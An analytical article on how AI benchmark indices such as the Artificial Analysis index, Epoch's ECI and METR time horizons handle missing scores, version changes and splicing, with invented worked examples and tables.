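An invented example shows what such rules do. Suppose four models, M1 to M4, come out in that order, and there are three tests, A, B and C, ordered from easiest to hardest. Testers ran M1 and M2 only on A and B, because C didn't exist yet. They ran M3 and M4 only on B and C, because A had become too easy. The scores in parentheses are what the models would have got on the tests they didn't take.

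| | A | B | C | Average of available scores | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 50% | 12% | (2%) | 31 | 21 |
| M2 | 82% | 38% | (8%) | 60 | 43 |
| M3 | (95%) | 73% | 27% | 50 | 65 |
| M4 | (99%) | 92% | 62% | 77 | 84 |

Averaging the available scores puts M3 ten points below M2, although M3 scored 73% and M2 scored 38% on B, the only test they both took. M3's average is lower because it took a hard test instead of the easy one M2 took.

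Counting missing scores as zero doesn't help, since M2 would still lead M3 by 40 to 33. Someone who knew why the scores were missing could do better by entering 0% for tests that were too hard and 100% for tests that were too easy. The averages would then be 21, 40, 67 and 85, which is close to the truth. But the same rule would give a weak new model 100% on A if nobody had tested it on A yet.

Mean win rate has the same flaw, even though it compares a model only with others that took the same test. M2 beats its only competitor on A and one of its three competitors on B, so its mean win rate is 0.67. M3 beats two of its three competitors on B but loses to its only competitor on C, so its mean win rate is 0.33.

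Head-to-head ratings rank the models in the right order. If each test counts as a contest between every two models that took it, the newer model wins every time. But because older models never win, a Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as the ratings move further apart, so the results don't determine the size of the gaps. To determine the gaps, the fit needs either some upsets, which Arena's thousands of votes supply, or a penalty on extreme ratings, in which case the gaps depend on the penalty.

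### Solving the example with log-odds

In a latent-trait model where every test has a slope of 1, the log-odds of a score equal the model's capability minus the test's difficulty. The eight available scores convert to these log-odds:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.0 | −2.0 | |
| M2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | |
| M3 | | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| M4 | | 2.5 | 0.5 |

When two models take the same test, the test's difficulty cancels out, so the difference between their log-odds is the difference in their capability. M2 is 1.5 above M1 on both A and B. M3 is 1.5 above M2 on B, and M4 is 1.5 above M3 on both B and C. The four models are therefore equally spaced, which we can work out without filling in any empty cells.

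The example guarantees this success because all twelve scores come from the same equation, with capabilities of 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 and difficulties of 0, 2 and 4. It shows that a latent-trait model can handle missing scores when its assumptions hold.

A time horizon can also handle these gaps, because it measures task difficulty by how long people take. Suppose people need about 1 hour for a task on A, 7 hours on B and 55 hours on C. Each model's curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, so two scores are enough to determine it. The 50% horizons are about 1, 4.5, 20 and 90 hours, again equally spaced on a logarithmic scale.

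### When a model doesn't fit the pattern

Now suppose M3's developer trained it for the kind of work in C, so that it scores 62% there instead of 27%, and nothing else changes. M4 still leads M3 by 1.5 on B, but the two are now level on C. A least-squares fit on the log-odds averages these two gaps, so M4's estimated lead falls from 1.5 to 0.75.

The fit treats M3's specialisation as noise and spreads its effect across several estimates. M3's capability rises from 3 to 3.375, while M4's falls from 4.5 to 4.125 even though its scores did not change. The difficulty of C falls from 4 to 3.25.

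The gaps in the table make this worse. If all four models had taken all three tests, M4's lead over M3 would be the average of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which is 1.0. M4's lead over M2 would stay at 3.0, but with the gaps it shrinks to about 2.6. M3 probably deserves some credit for its skill at C, but how much it gets, and how much M4 loses, depends on which tests people happened to run.

An error in B would be harder to notice, because B is the only link between the two older models and the two newer ones. Suppose the developers of M3 and M4 both trained for B, which raised their scores there to 88% and 97%. The fit would then place M3 at 2.5 units above M2 instead of 1.5, and overestimate C's difficulty. It would also match all eight scores perfectly, so no one could detect the mistake from the data. Real indices usually have many linking tests, which makes such a large error less likely, but it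 could still happen if developers trained for most of them.

M3's 62% on C would affect time horizons differently. M4's horizon would stay at 90 hours because it doesn't depend on other models' scores. But M3's success rate would barely fall between 7-hour and 55-hour tasks, and extending that flat curve to 50% would give M3 a horizon of about 400 hours. With only two scores per model, one unusual result can badly distort a horizon. METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were a milder form of this problem.

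### How badly averages fail

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) tested averaging and a latent-trait fit on simulated data, where the right ranking is known. Kang chose an ability for each system and a difficulty for each test, generated successes and failures from the standard latent-trait equation, and hid some of the results. Kang then tested whether each method could recover the order of the true abilities from the remaining results.

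Three of the four scenarios had missing scores. In these, Kang deliberately gave a mediocre system only easy tests and the best system mostly hard ones. The difficulty gap in the table is the distance on the latent scale between the easiest and hardest tests. It was 4 in the example above. The last two columns give the rank correlation with the true order, averaged over 20 runs.

| Scenario | Cells filled | Difficulty gap | Averaging | Latent-trait fit |
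|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tests | 100% | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity products | 67% | 3.5 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

For comparison, swapping M2 and M3 in a list of four models gives a rank correlation of 0.8. The cybersecurity table was fuller than the one for self-driving cars, but averaging did worse on it because its tests differed more in difficulty.

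Kang then varied the share of missing cells from 0 to 70% and the difficulty gap from 0.5 to 5. The correlation for averaging fell as low as 0.24 when the missing cells depended on difficulty, but never below 0.77 when they were random. The latent-trait fit stayed above 0.99 throughout, provided that each system had taken at least two tests and each test had results for at least three systems. So gaps alone do moderate damage to an average, and most of the harm comes from giving different systems tests of different difficulty. AI benchmark tables have this problem, and they are around 80 or 90% empty, which is sparser than anything in the simulation.

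The latent-trait fit had an unfair advantage because the data came from the equation it was fitting. Kang acknowledges this and doesn't claim that real evaluations follow the equation. Unlike M3 in the altered example, no system in the simulation was unusually good at one test. The study is therefore good evidence that averaging can fail badly, but little evidence of how well latent-trait models do on real scores.

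Lin and Lin provide some evidence on that, because they also compared methods by how well they predicted rankings on hidden benchmarks. In their larger comparison, with 120 hidden benchmarks, the average rank correlations were:

| Method | Rank correlation with hidden benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fill each gap with the benchmark's average, then extract the main component | 0.652 |
| Average the available scores after standardising each benchmark | 0.765 |
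| Extract a main component from the filled cells only | 0.779 |
| Fit an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, as in ECI | 0.799 |
| Fit a straight line to each benchmark | 0.815 |

Filling gaps with the benchmark's average did worst by a wide margin. In a table that is 90% empty, this makes most entries averages, which presumably pulls models with few scores towards the middle. The S-shaped curves did better than averaging, but only by 0.03, and the difference between curves and straight lines wasn't statistically significant.

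Averaging did much better here than in the worst of Kang's simulations. One likely reason is that developers mostly publish scores on the benchmarks that are current when they release a model. The models with scores on a given hidden benchmark therefore tend to be similar in age and to have been scored on similar benchmarks. This kind of check includes few comparisons like the one between M2 and M3, where averaging goes wrong, but a trend over several years depends on such comparisons.

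### Missing scores also change the weights

Fixed weights affect models differently when the models have scores on different tests. Lin and Lin encountered this problem with their rule that near-duplicate benchmarks split a single weight. If a benchmark appears five times in the table, each copy gets a fifth of the weight. The benchmark then counts at full weight for a model with scores on all five copies, but at only a fifth of that weight for a model with a score on one.

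The rule worked when the copies were complete, but not when each copy had scores for only a quarter of the models scored on the original. In that case, adding the copies moved models by an average of 0.76 places under the rule, more than the 0.68 places they moved when every copy had full weight. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it has scores on, which cut the average movement to 0.15 places.

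The same thing would happen in a weighted composite that skipped missing tests. If a model had no FrontierCode score and the AA index rescaled the other weights, Terminal-Bench would determine the model's whole Coding score instead of 40% of it. The published weights would apply only to models with complete results.

### Complete rows or a minimum number of scores

The AA index avoids missing scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company tests all models under identical conditions and combines each model's results on all nine evaluations. The weighted average therefore compares every model on the same tests.

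However, this leaves some models without a total. Raschka found pages at Artificial Analysis for 87 of the 110 models in his gallery. On 2 November 2026, soon after the release of version 5.0, only 15 of them had a total under the new version. The others couldn't be compared with new models on the current scale. Raschka also notes that a page may show an estimate while an independent evaluation is pending, so not every published total comes from a complete set of results.

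A model with a score on every test can still have gaps within a test, which Artificial Analysis mostly counts as failures. GDP.pdf scores every model out of 500 attempts, and missing attempts count as zero. On HLE-Diamond, 272 of the 1,000 questions include an image. Models that can't accept images get only the text of those questions, but their score still covers all 1,000. A text-only model that got all 272 wrong could score at most 72.8%, which would lower its index score by up to 2.7 points. This penalty is reasonable if the index is meant to measure what a model can do for a user, but less so if it is meant to measure reasoning about text.

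Technical faults aren't evidence about a model's capability. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and withholds results compromised by persistent failures. If every available provider of a proprietary model blocks a question, the model's score may fall, though Artificial Analysis says the effect isn't material.

ECI allows empty cells but requires at least four scores per model, which Epoch AI says keeps the values stable and fair. None of the models in the example would qualify, since each has only two. Only scores between 10% and 90% now count towards the minimum, so M4 would have just one that counts.

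Ho and colleagues tried different minimums and got similar estimates for most models, but lower minimums produced more models with estimated capabilities well above or below what one would expect. A minimum also can't guarantee that the tests are linked. A model with four scores would meet it, but if no other model had taken those tests, there would be no basis for comparing it with the others.

### Why published scores aren't a random sample

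A latent-trait model can handle missing scores as long as a score's absence doesn't depend on the score itself, beyond what the AI model's other scores already reveal. The gaps don't have to be random. In the example, they depended entirely on when the models came out, and the fit still recovered the right spacing. Skipping M3 on A because it would obviously do well is harmless, since its results on B and C already imply about 95% on A. But leaving out a score because it was surprisingly low can distort the fit.

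Suppose M3 also took two more tests that are as hard as B, and scored 82% on one and 62% on the other. These scores imply capabilities of 3.5 and 2.5, which average to its true capability of 3. If its developer publishes only the 82%, the estimate from these tests is 3.5, which is too high by a third of the distance between one model and the next. The same happens when a developer tries several prompts or settings and reports only the best result, except that the table then has a score in that cell and only the lower ones are missing.

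If all developers published scores selectively to the same extent on every test, it would hardly affect an index such as ECI, because the tests would look easier than they are but the differences between models would stay about the same. The bias comes from differences in how selective developers are. A developer that publishes everything looks worse than one that publishes only its best results, and if developers become more selective over time, progress looks faster than it was.

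Lin and Lin tested the effect of selection on a separate set of 143 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, for which they had nearly all the scores. They hid some scores, either at random or in a way that depended on the scores themselves. With the same number hidden, their curve-fitting methods did worse when the gaps depended strongly on the scores. This shows that such selection can do harm, but the test doesn't measure how much selection there is in published results. Lin and Lin say they couldn't identify how developers decide what to report.

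The check by Ho and colleagues for benchmarks that developers favour doesn't settle this either, because it would miss a developer that reported its good results on a popular benchmark and withheld its bad ones. One published result from any leading developer was enough to put a benchmark in the favoured group. Where a model had several scores on one benchmark under different settings, they also took the highest, which favours models that people tested more often.

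Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best scores. To limit the effect, it runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which include good and bad scores alike. This should reduce the bias for recent models, but for the older benchmarks that extend ECI's range of difficulty, Epoch AI took the scores from developers' own reports. If developers left out poor scores there, early models would look better than they were and progress would look slower, unless developers were equally selective about the later models that link the old benchmarks to the new ones.

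## How published values and trends shift when tests or methods change

Gaps in the table already distort an index at a single date. Comparing values from different dates adds another problem, because the makers of an index keep revising it, and the values of old models change when they do. This drift has four main causes:

- The makers replace tests, usually because the leading models have become too good at them.
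- Someone corrects a faulty test, or its questions and answers leak into training data.
- The graders or the harness change.
- The makers redo the statistical fit, with new data or a new method.

A new edition often involves several of these at once, which makes their separate effects hard to work out.

### The AA index from version 3 to version 5

Artificial Analysis's changelog lists nine editions of its index for 2026. The table leaves out two small editions from September, 4.3.1 and 4.3.2.

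| Version | Start | Main changes | Top score at or near launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Added two agentic tests | 73 (by the end of the version) |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Replaced three saturated tests, introduced category weights | 50 or 51 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Upgraded three tests, removed one, gave agentic tasks more weight | 60 |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | Changed graders and updated one test | 63 |
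| 4.2 | September 2026 | Added two tests, removed GPQA Diamond | not stated |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Replaced two tests | 53 |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Replaced or revised most tests, set new weights | 58 |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | Regraded CritPt | not stated |

A chart of these top scores would fall by almost a third in January, regain a little over half of the loss by August, and fall again in September, though neither fall came from models getting worse.

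The drop in January shows this most clearly, because the same model was at the top before and after. Aigazine lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 among the models that scored 73 on version 3.0, and a chart in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows it at 51 on version 4.0. Version 4.0 added CritPt, a test on which GPT-5.2 had the highest score of any model at only 11.5%, according to VentureBeat. The same article cites an estimate by Artificial Analysis that the index's 95% confidence interval is under ±1%. That estimate comes from running the same tests repeatedly, so it doesn't measure how far values move when the tests change.

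Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep its index stable during several major model launches. It then decided that models were improving too quickly to wait for version 5, so it released some of the planned changes early, as version 4.2.

### The same models on different versions

The next table shows values for six models across last summer's changes. The version 4.1 values come from Artificial Analysis (2026), except those for models added in July, which come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The version 4.1.1 values for the last two models come from OpenAI's launch table, and the version 4.3 values come from Artificial Analysis's announcement of that version.

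| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | | 47 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 65.7 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 61.2 | 53 |

All six models lost points, from about 8 for Astra to 16 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 4.5 points on version 4.1.1, but the two tied on version 4.3.

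Replacing a single test accounts for much of this. Version 4.3 of the index replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 at the same weight of 10%. Claude Opus 5 scored 89% on the old test and 49% on the new one, so the swap lowered its index value by 4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 89% to 39.9%, which lowered its value by 4.9 points. Astra scored 59.1% on the new test, which puts it 1.9 index points ahead of Sol there. On the old test it could have gained at most 1.1 index points on Sol, because Sol was only 11 percentage points from a perfect score. This helps explain why Astra's lead over Sol on the whole index grew from 4 points in version 4.2 to 6 in version 4.3.

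Version 5.0 raised some models' scores and lowered others. Astra rose from 53 to 57, while GLM-5.3, which had scored at least 42 on version 4.3, dropped to 32. Mistral Large 4 went from 38 in October to 26.0 in the snapshot that Raschka took on 2 November. Comparing its new score with another model's October score could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. Raschka avoids this by storing the version and date with every score and showing the two versions as separate entries. If an update fails, his program stops instead of leaving old scores in the new snapshot.

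### Corrected and leaked tests

Correcting a test also creates a break in the series. Epoch AI's June 2026 correction of FrontierMath Tier 4 repaired 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Suppose a model had solved 19 of the original 50, or 38%, and none of those 19 were removed. Its score would rise to 19 out of 43, or 44%, without any new solutions. If the model had also answered all 12 repaired problems correctly but the old grading had marked those answers wrong, its score would rise to 72%.

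Such a correction affects the two main kinds of index differently. In a weighted composite where the test has a weight of 10%, a rise from 38% to 44% adds 0.6 points to the model's value. In a latent-trait index, the test's estimated difficulty can absorb most of the change. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, the same rise is equivalent to about 3 ECI points. If every model's log-odds rose by the same amount, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall by about 3 points and the models' values would stay the same. However, this requires scores for the old models on the corrected test too. If the fit mixed old models' scores on the faulty test with new models' scores on the corrected one, the new models would look better than they are.

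Leaks are harder to detect because the index itself doesn't change. If a developer trains on a test's questions, deliberately or not, its new models score higher on that test without being more capable in general, and the trend rises too fast. Artificial Analysis has responded by giving more weight to tests with private questions or answers. These tests made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.0.

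Artificial Analysis reports that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5.0. This counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due for release soon afterwards, as an open-weight model. IT之家 takes the wider gap as a sign that private tests had removed the inflation that public question sets gave to open models' scores. That is possible, and Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks.

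However, the detailed results don't fit this explanation very well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was furthest behind on two public tests, HLE-Diamond (37% against 68%) and Terminal-Bench-Science (34% against 63%). It does lead on another public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the explanation may still be partly right. But version 5.0 also changed what the index measures, and open models may just be weaker at the new kinds of tasks.

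### New graders and new tools

Version 4.1.1 nearly isolates the effect of changing graders. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests with a single newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna, and updated a fourth test, on banking tasks, to its latest version with a corrected grader. Most models' scores changed by less than one point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 changed the most, gaining 2.7 points. The top models stayed the same, although Muse Spark's gain was larger than Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

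Some of these changes are unavoidable. The grader for AA-Omniscience was originally a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google deprecated that model during version 4.0, so Artificial Analysis had to replace it, and it changed the grader again in August. Any index that uses commercial AI models as graders will have the same problem, because developers retire old models every few months.

Changes to the harness can have similar effects. Artificial Analysis used to stop programs on the coding test SciCode after 60 seconds, so slow but correct code counted as a failure. Version 4.2 raised the limit to 300 seconds. Version 4.1 gave agents 250 turns instead of 100 on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also came with a different harness from the one Artificial Analysis used for version 2.1, so harder tasks may not explain all of Claude Opus 5's 40-point fall.

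Ratings on the index's Elo-rated tests can also drift because each new model can change the ratings of the others. Freezing each model's rating when it joins the index prevents this, but models that joined months apart then have ratings from different pools of opponents. In version 4.3.2, Artificial Analysis also began calculating the ratings with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. It reports that the AA-Briefcase ratings shifted but the order of the models stayed largely the same.

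### Why joining two versions is difficult

A splice is a rule for putting two versions of an index on one scale, using models that have scores on both. Suppose the link model $L$ has the value $I_1(L)$ on the old version and $I_2(L)$ on the new one. There are two simple ways to convert another model's new value $I_2(m)$:

$$\text{additive: } I_2(m) + \big[I_1(L) - I_2(L)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{ratio: } I_2(m)\cdot\frac{I_1(L)}{I_2(L)}$$

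The four invented models M1 to M4, which were evenly spaced in true capability, illustrate what can go wrong when an index changes its tests. Version 1 of the index averages tests A and B, and version 2 replaces A with the much harder test C. M2, which we use to link the two versions, scores 60 on version 1 and 23 on version 2.

| | True version 1 | True version 2 | Additive splice | Ratio splice |
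|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 31 | 7 | 31 (old value) | 31 (old value) |
| M2 | 60 | 23 | 60 | 60 |
| M3 | 84 | 50 | 87 | 130 |
| M4 | 96 | 77 | 114 | 201 |

M4 would have scored 96 on version 1, but both splices put it above 100, the highest possible score on that version. Neither rule works as a conversion because the difference between the versions varies by model. It is 24 points for M1, 37 for M2, 34 for M3 and 19 for M4.

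Someone who only wants the trend might still accept the additive splice. Its steps are 29, 27 and 27 points, close to the even spacing of the true capabilities. The ratio splice has steps of 29, 70 and 71 points, so it shows an acceleration that never happened. But the additive splice does well here partly because the models happen to be in the middle range of each version while it is in use. If the makers had kept version 1 until M4 came out, the last step would have been 12 points instead of 27.

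The same difficulty arises with the AA index. Here are the results of converting Astra's 53 on version 4.3 back to version 4.1 with three different link models:

| Link model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Astra, additive splice | Astra, ratio splice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 63 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 65 | 67 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | 69 | 86 |

Astra's actual value on version 4.1.1 was 61.2, and most models' values differed only slightly between that version and version 4.1. All six estimates are too high, and the ones based on MiMo have the largest errors. Using a link model close to the one we want to convert reduces the error, but even Fable 5 gives an error of about two points, half of Fable 5.1's lead over Astra on version 4.1.1.

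A more flexible formula, one that stretches scores as well as shifting them, wouldn't necessarily help. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5.0, a factor of 1.45. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap grew from 10 points to 20, a factor of 2. If one such formula converted both models' scores, the two factors would be the same, apart from rounding.

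### The official long series

The Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched with version 5.0, covers the main language models since November 2022. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate across the company's evaluations. The page uses it to chart capability over time and uses the AA index to rank current models. In effect, the Progress Index links old and new models through all the individual tests they share rather than through their totals on two versions.

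The blogger datamager wanted an index that works like a school entrance exam with new questions every year, and used item response theory to put the best models since early 2023 on one scale with no upper limit. On this scale, the frontier rose by nearly 1,900 points in three and a half years. That number depends on the blogger's choice of unit, so it can't be compared with points on any other index.

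These scales remove the breaks caused by replacing tests, but their makers have to estimate them from data, and the estimates change when the data change.

### Why old ECI values move

Epoch AI fits ECI jointly to all the scores it has, and warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data haven't changed. For example, if several new models do better than expected on an old benchmark, the fit may lower that benchmark's estimated difficulty, which makes every older model's score on it less impressive.

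The anchors can spread such changes across the whole scale. Say the fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.0 on the internal scale, GPT-5 at 3.0 and a new model at 3.8. With the two anchors set to 130 and 150, the new model has an ECI of 166. Now suppose new data raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 3.05 and change nothing else. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so the new model falls to

$$130 + 20\cdot\frac{3.8-2.0}{3.05-2.0} \approx 164.3$$

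A model below Claude 3.5 Sonnet would move up slightly. The trend would also be about 5% less steep, because each internal unit now equals 19 ECI points instead of 20.

Ho and colleagues used the earlier version of the method to analyse data from 2023 onwards, then repeated the analysis with roughly 100 additional scores from earlier years. GPT-5 went from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62, so the gap between them shrank by about 6%, even though the added scores came from older models. The estimated rate of progress fell much more, from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Most of that fall must have come from including slower early years in the trend, since the values for later models barely changed.

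Some revisions are larger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put GPT-4 at 125.8, while a Globaia chart based on Epoch AI's data puts it at 122. GPT-4 hasn't changed since March 2023, so the difference of almost 4 points must come from the index. At 15 points a year, the frontier takes about three months to gain that much.

The change to a Bayesian fit in November 2026 is another break in the series. It affects every model at once because the new fit weights scores differently, especially those near 0 or 100%. Measuring this effect requires running both methods on the same data, because charts from before and after the change may also differ in the results that went into the index, which Epoch AI updates from time to time. According to Aigazine, Epoch AI had already switched from separate values for each configuration of a model to one value based on the model's best result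 across all settings. If so, models tested under many settings would have gained the most.

When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, 95% of the resulting trends rose by between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. That range is almost as wide as the trend's published confidence interval, 0.45 to 0.67, which reflects how closely the models follow a straight line and doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tests. Over three years, a rate of 0.43 implies a gain of 1.3 units and a rate of 0.64 implies a gain of 1.9, a difference of more than a year of progress at the central rate.

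### METR's revisions

A model's time horizon changes when METR revises its tasks, human completion times or analysis, but not when METR evaluates new models.

METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes. In January 2026, using the larger task set of Time Horizon 1.1, it raised the estimate to 214 minutes, a 56% increase for a model that hadn't changed. In March, METR corrected an error in its fit, and the correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would have put GPT-5 at about 171 minutes.

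These changes look smaller when compared with the speed of the trend. Time Horizon 1.1 gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a 56% increase takes about two months, and a 20% cut equals about one month of growth. The correction had little effect on the slope. Two years of growth at that rate is 8.2 doublings. Cutting only the latest values by 20% removes a third of a doubling, which would raise the doubling time to about 93 days.

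METR measures difficulty in human working time, which in principle means the same in every edition, so it can add new tasks to the scale without a link model. But GPT-5's change shows that tasks of the same length in two collections can differ in how hard they are for an AI model. METR's task set of November 2026 differs even more from its predecessor, so a jump between the last horizon from the old set and the first from the new one could also come from such a difference in difficulty.

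### Forecasting questions that depend on an index

A revision can affect how a bet on an index is settled. Suppose someone had asked in July 2026 whether any model would reach 65 on the AA index by the end of October. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on version 4.1.1, so the answer is yes if any official value counts. But version 5.0 came out four days before the deadline, and its top score was 58, so the answer is no if only the value on the last day counts.

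Manifold's question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves to the highest ECI that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI changes the method, the scale or the set of benchmarks before then, the person resolving the question uses the latest official scores. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, that person may adjust them to be comparable with the original ones or declare the result ambiguous. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, makes the final decision.

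Traders therefore have to predict Epoch AI's revisions as well as AI progress, and some revisions have already happened. The question describes ECI as combining 37 benchmarks, but by June it combined 41, and the Bayesian fit followed in November. Each answer is a 5-point range, such as 170 to 175, which isn't much wider than the change in GPT-4's value. The frontier is at 174 on Globaia's chart, so even a refit that moved the top model by one point could change which range is correct.

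The rule also doesn't define when scores have changed meaning. Epoch AI has said it may revisit the anchors. Changing them would only stretch and shift the ECI scale, so two models with values on both scales would be enough to convert every score back exactly. A new method or new benchmarks can change the order of models as well as the relative distances between them, and then no exact conversion exists.

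Question writers can avoid most of these shifts by naming an edition, but its makers may stop updating it before the deadline, as happened with version 4.1.1 of the AA index within a month. Another option is to ask about the gap between two models' scores in the same edition, such as whether the best model of 2026 will be at least 20 ECI points above GPT-5. Shifting the whole scale wouldn't change the answer, but stretching it could.

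## What the number tells a reader about level and pace

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from two index values even when both come from the same edition. For each method, the table gives one conclusion that a value supports and one that it only seems to support.

| Published value | Sound conclusion | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 58 on the AA index (version 5.0) | The model did better overall on the index's nine tests than a model with 32 on the same version | It solves 58% of tasks, or AI is 58% of the way to some goal |
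| ECI of 160 | The model is ahead of GPT-5 by half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | It is 7% more capable than GPT-5 |
| Lead of 100 points on Arena | Visitors would prefer its answer about 64% of the time | Its answers are right and the other model's are wrong |
| Mean win rate of 70% | On an average test, it beats 70% of the other models in the pool | It answers 70% of questions correctly |
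| 50% time horizon of two hours | It completes about half of METR's test tasks that take skilled people two hours | It can take over any two-hour job |

Some components of the AA index aren't shares of tasks solved, so although the index looks like a percentage, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 58 doesn't mean that it solved 58% of some set of tasks. A score of 100 doesn't represent human level either, and a model's distance from 100 mostly reflects how hard the current tests are.

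The time horizon is the only one of these numbers expressed in a unit people use outside AI, although METR's hours refer mainly to software tasks.

### Making an ECI value concrete

An ECI value means little by itself, so readers have to compare models. Epoch AI's September 2026 data lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, so the best models passed 160 in the spring of 2026. Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a unit, since many people have used both. That gap is 24 points in the September data, so a model at 160 is above GPT-5 by about 0.4 of the gap.

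Such comparisons help only readers who remember what the older models could do. Ho and colleagues admit that these memories are vague, and that it's hard to say what a system two jumps ahead of today's best could do. People's impressions also depend on speed and price, which ECI leaves out. A specialised model can have a low ECI but be very good in its own field.

Epoch AI's curves of expected benchmark scores are more concrete. An early edition of the index included them for three mathematics tests. GPT-4, at about 126 on the index, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5, at 150, scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. A reader who knows these tests can see roughly what the 24-point difference between the models meant in mathematics.

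The curves give averages, and individual models can be far from them. In the same data, four models had ECI values between 138.3 and 138.6. Their scores on OTIS Mock AIME were:

- Claude Opus 4.1: 40%
- Claude Opus 4: 42%
- o3-mini: 64%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 73%

The curves also convert the index only into scores on the kind of tests used to build it, so they don't show how well a model would do at other work.

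### From ECI to hours

A conversion from ECI to time horizon could give readers both the breadth of ECI and the familiar unit of METR's measure. Ho and colleagues took the models for which METR had published horizons, fitted a straight line between capability $C$ and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The result, in minutes, was

$$h = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

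The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.85, so capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond scores alone gave 0.75, and the median $R^2$ for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but on only about ten models.

Even with an $R^2$ of 0.85, the formula can be far off for individual models. The table compares its results with METR's original measurements, as listed in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

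| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | Horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

Both Claude models had at least twice the horizon that the formula gives. This fits their strength in software, which makes up most of METR's tasks but only part of ECI. The formula overestimates the horizons of o3 and GPT-5, perhaps because METR ran them at medium reasoning effort while Ho and colleagues used their capability scores at high effort.

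By the formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. With Epoch AI's anchor, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that is about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI rounded this to about 5 points per doubling when it launched ECI. In December 2025, GPT-5 had an ECI of 150, and METR had measured its horizon at 137 minutes. By the 5-point rule, a model at 160 should have four times that horizon, or about nine hours. But Claude Opus 4.5 also had an ECI of 150, and METR measured its horizon at 289 minutes. The two confidence intervals overlap widely, so part of the difference may be noise.

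Readers should be especially careful with conversions beyond the range of the data. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their trend to a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and convert it into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. But at 4.4 their formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of 168 hours. They seem to have used a capability closer to 4.5 and weeks of 168 hours. METR's horizons measure working time, so 17 weeks of 168 hours would be about 70 working weeks.

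### Whether equal steps are equal

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. Time horizons, for example, grow exponentially with ECI.

A bounded score distorts the pace of progress, which is one reason to prefer such a scale. The four invented models M1 to M4, whose capabilities were evenly spaced, scored 12%, 38%, 73% and 92% on test B. The gains of 26, 35 and 19 points look like an acceleration followed by a slowdown. A fifth model, another equal step ahead, would score 98%, a gain of only 6 points.

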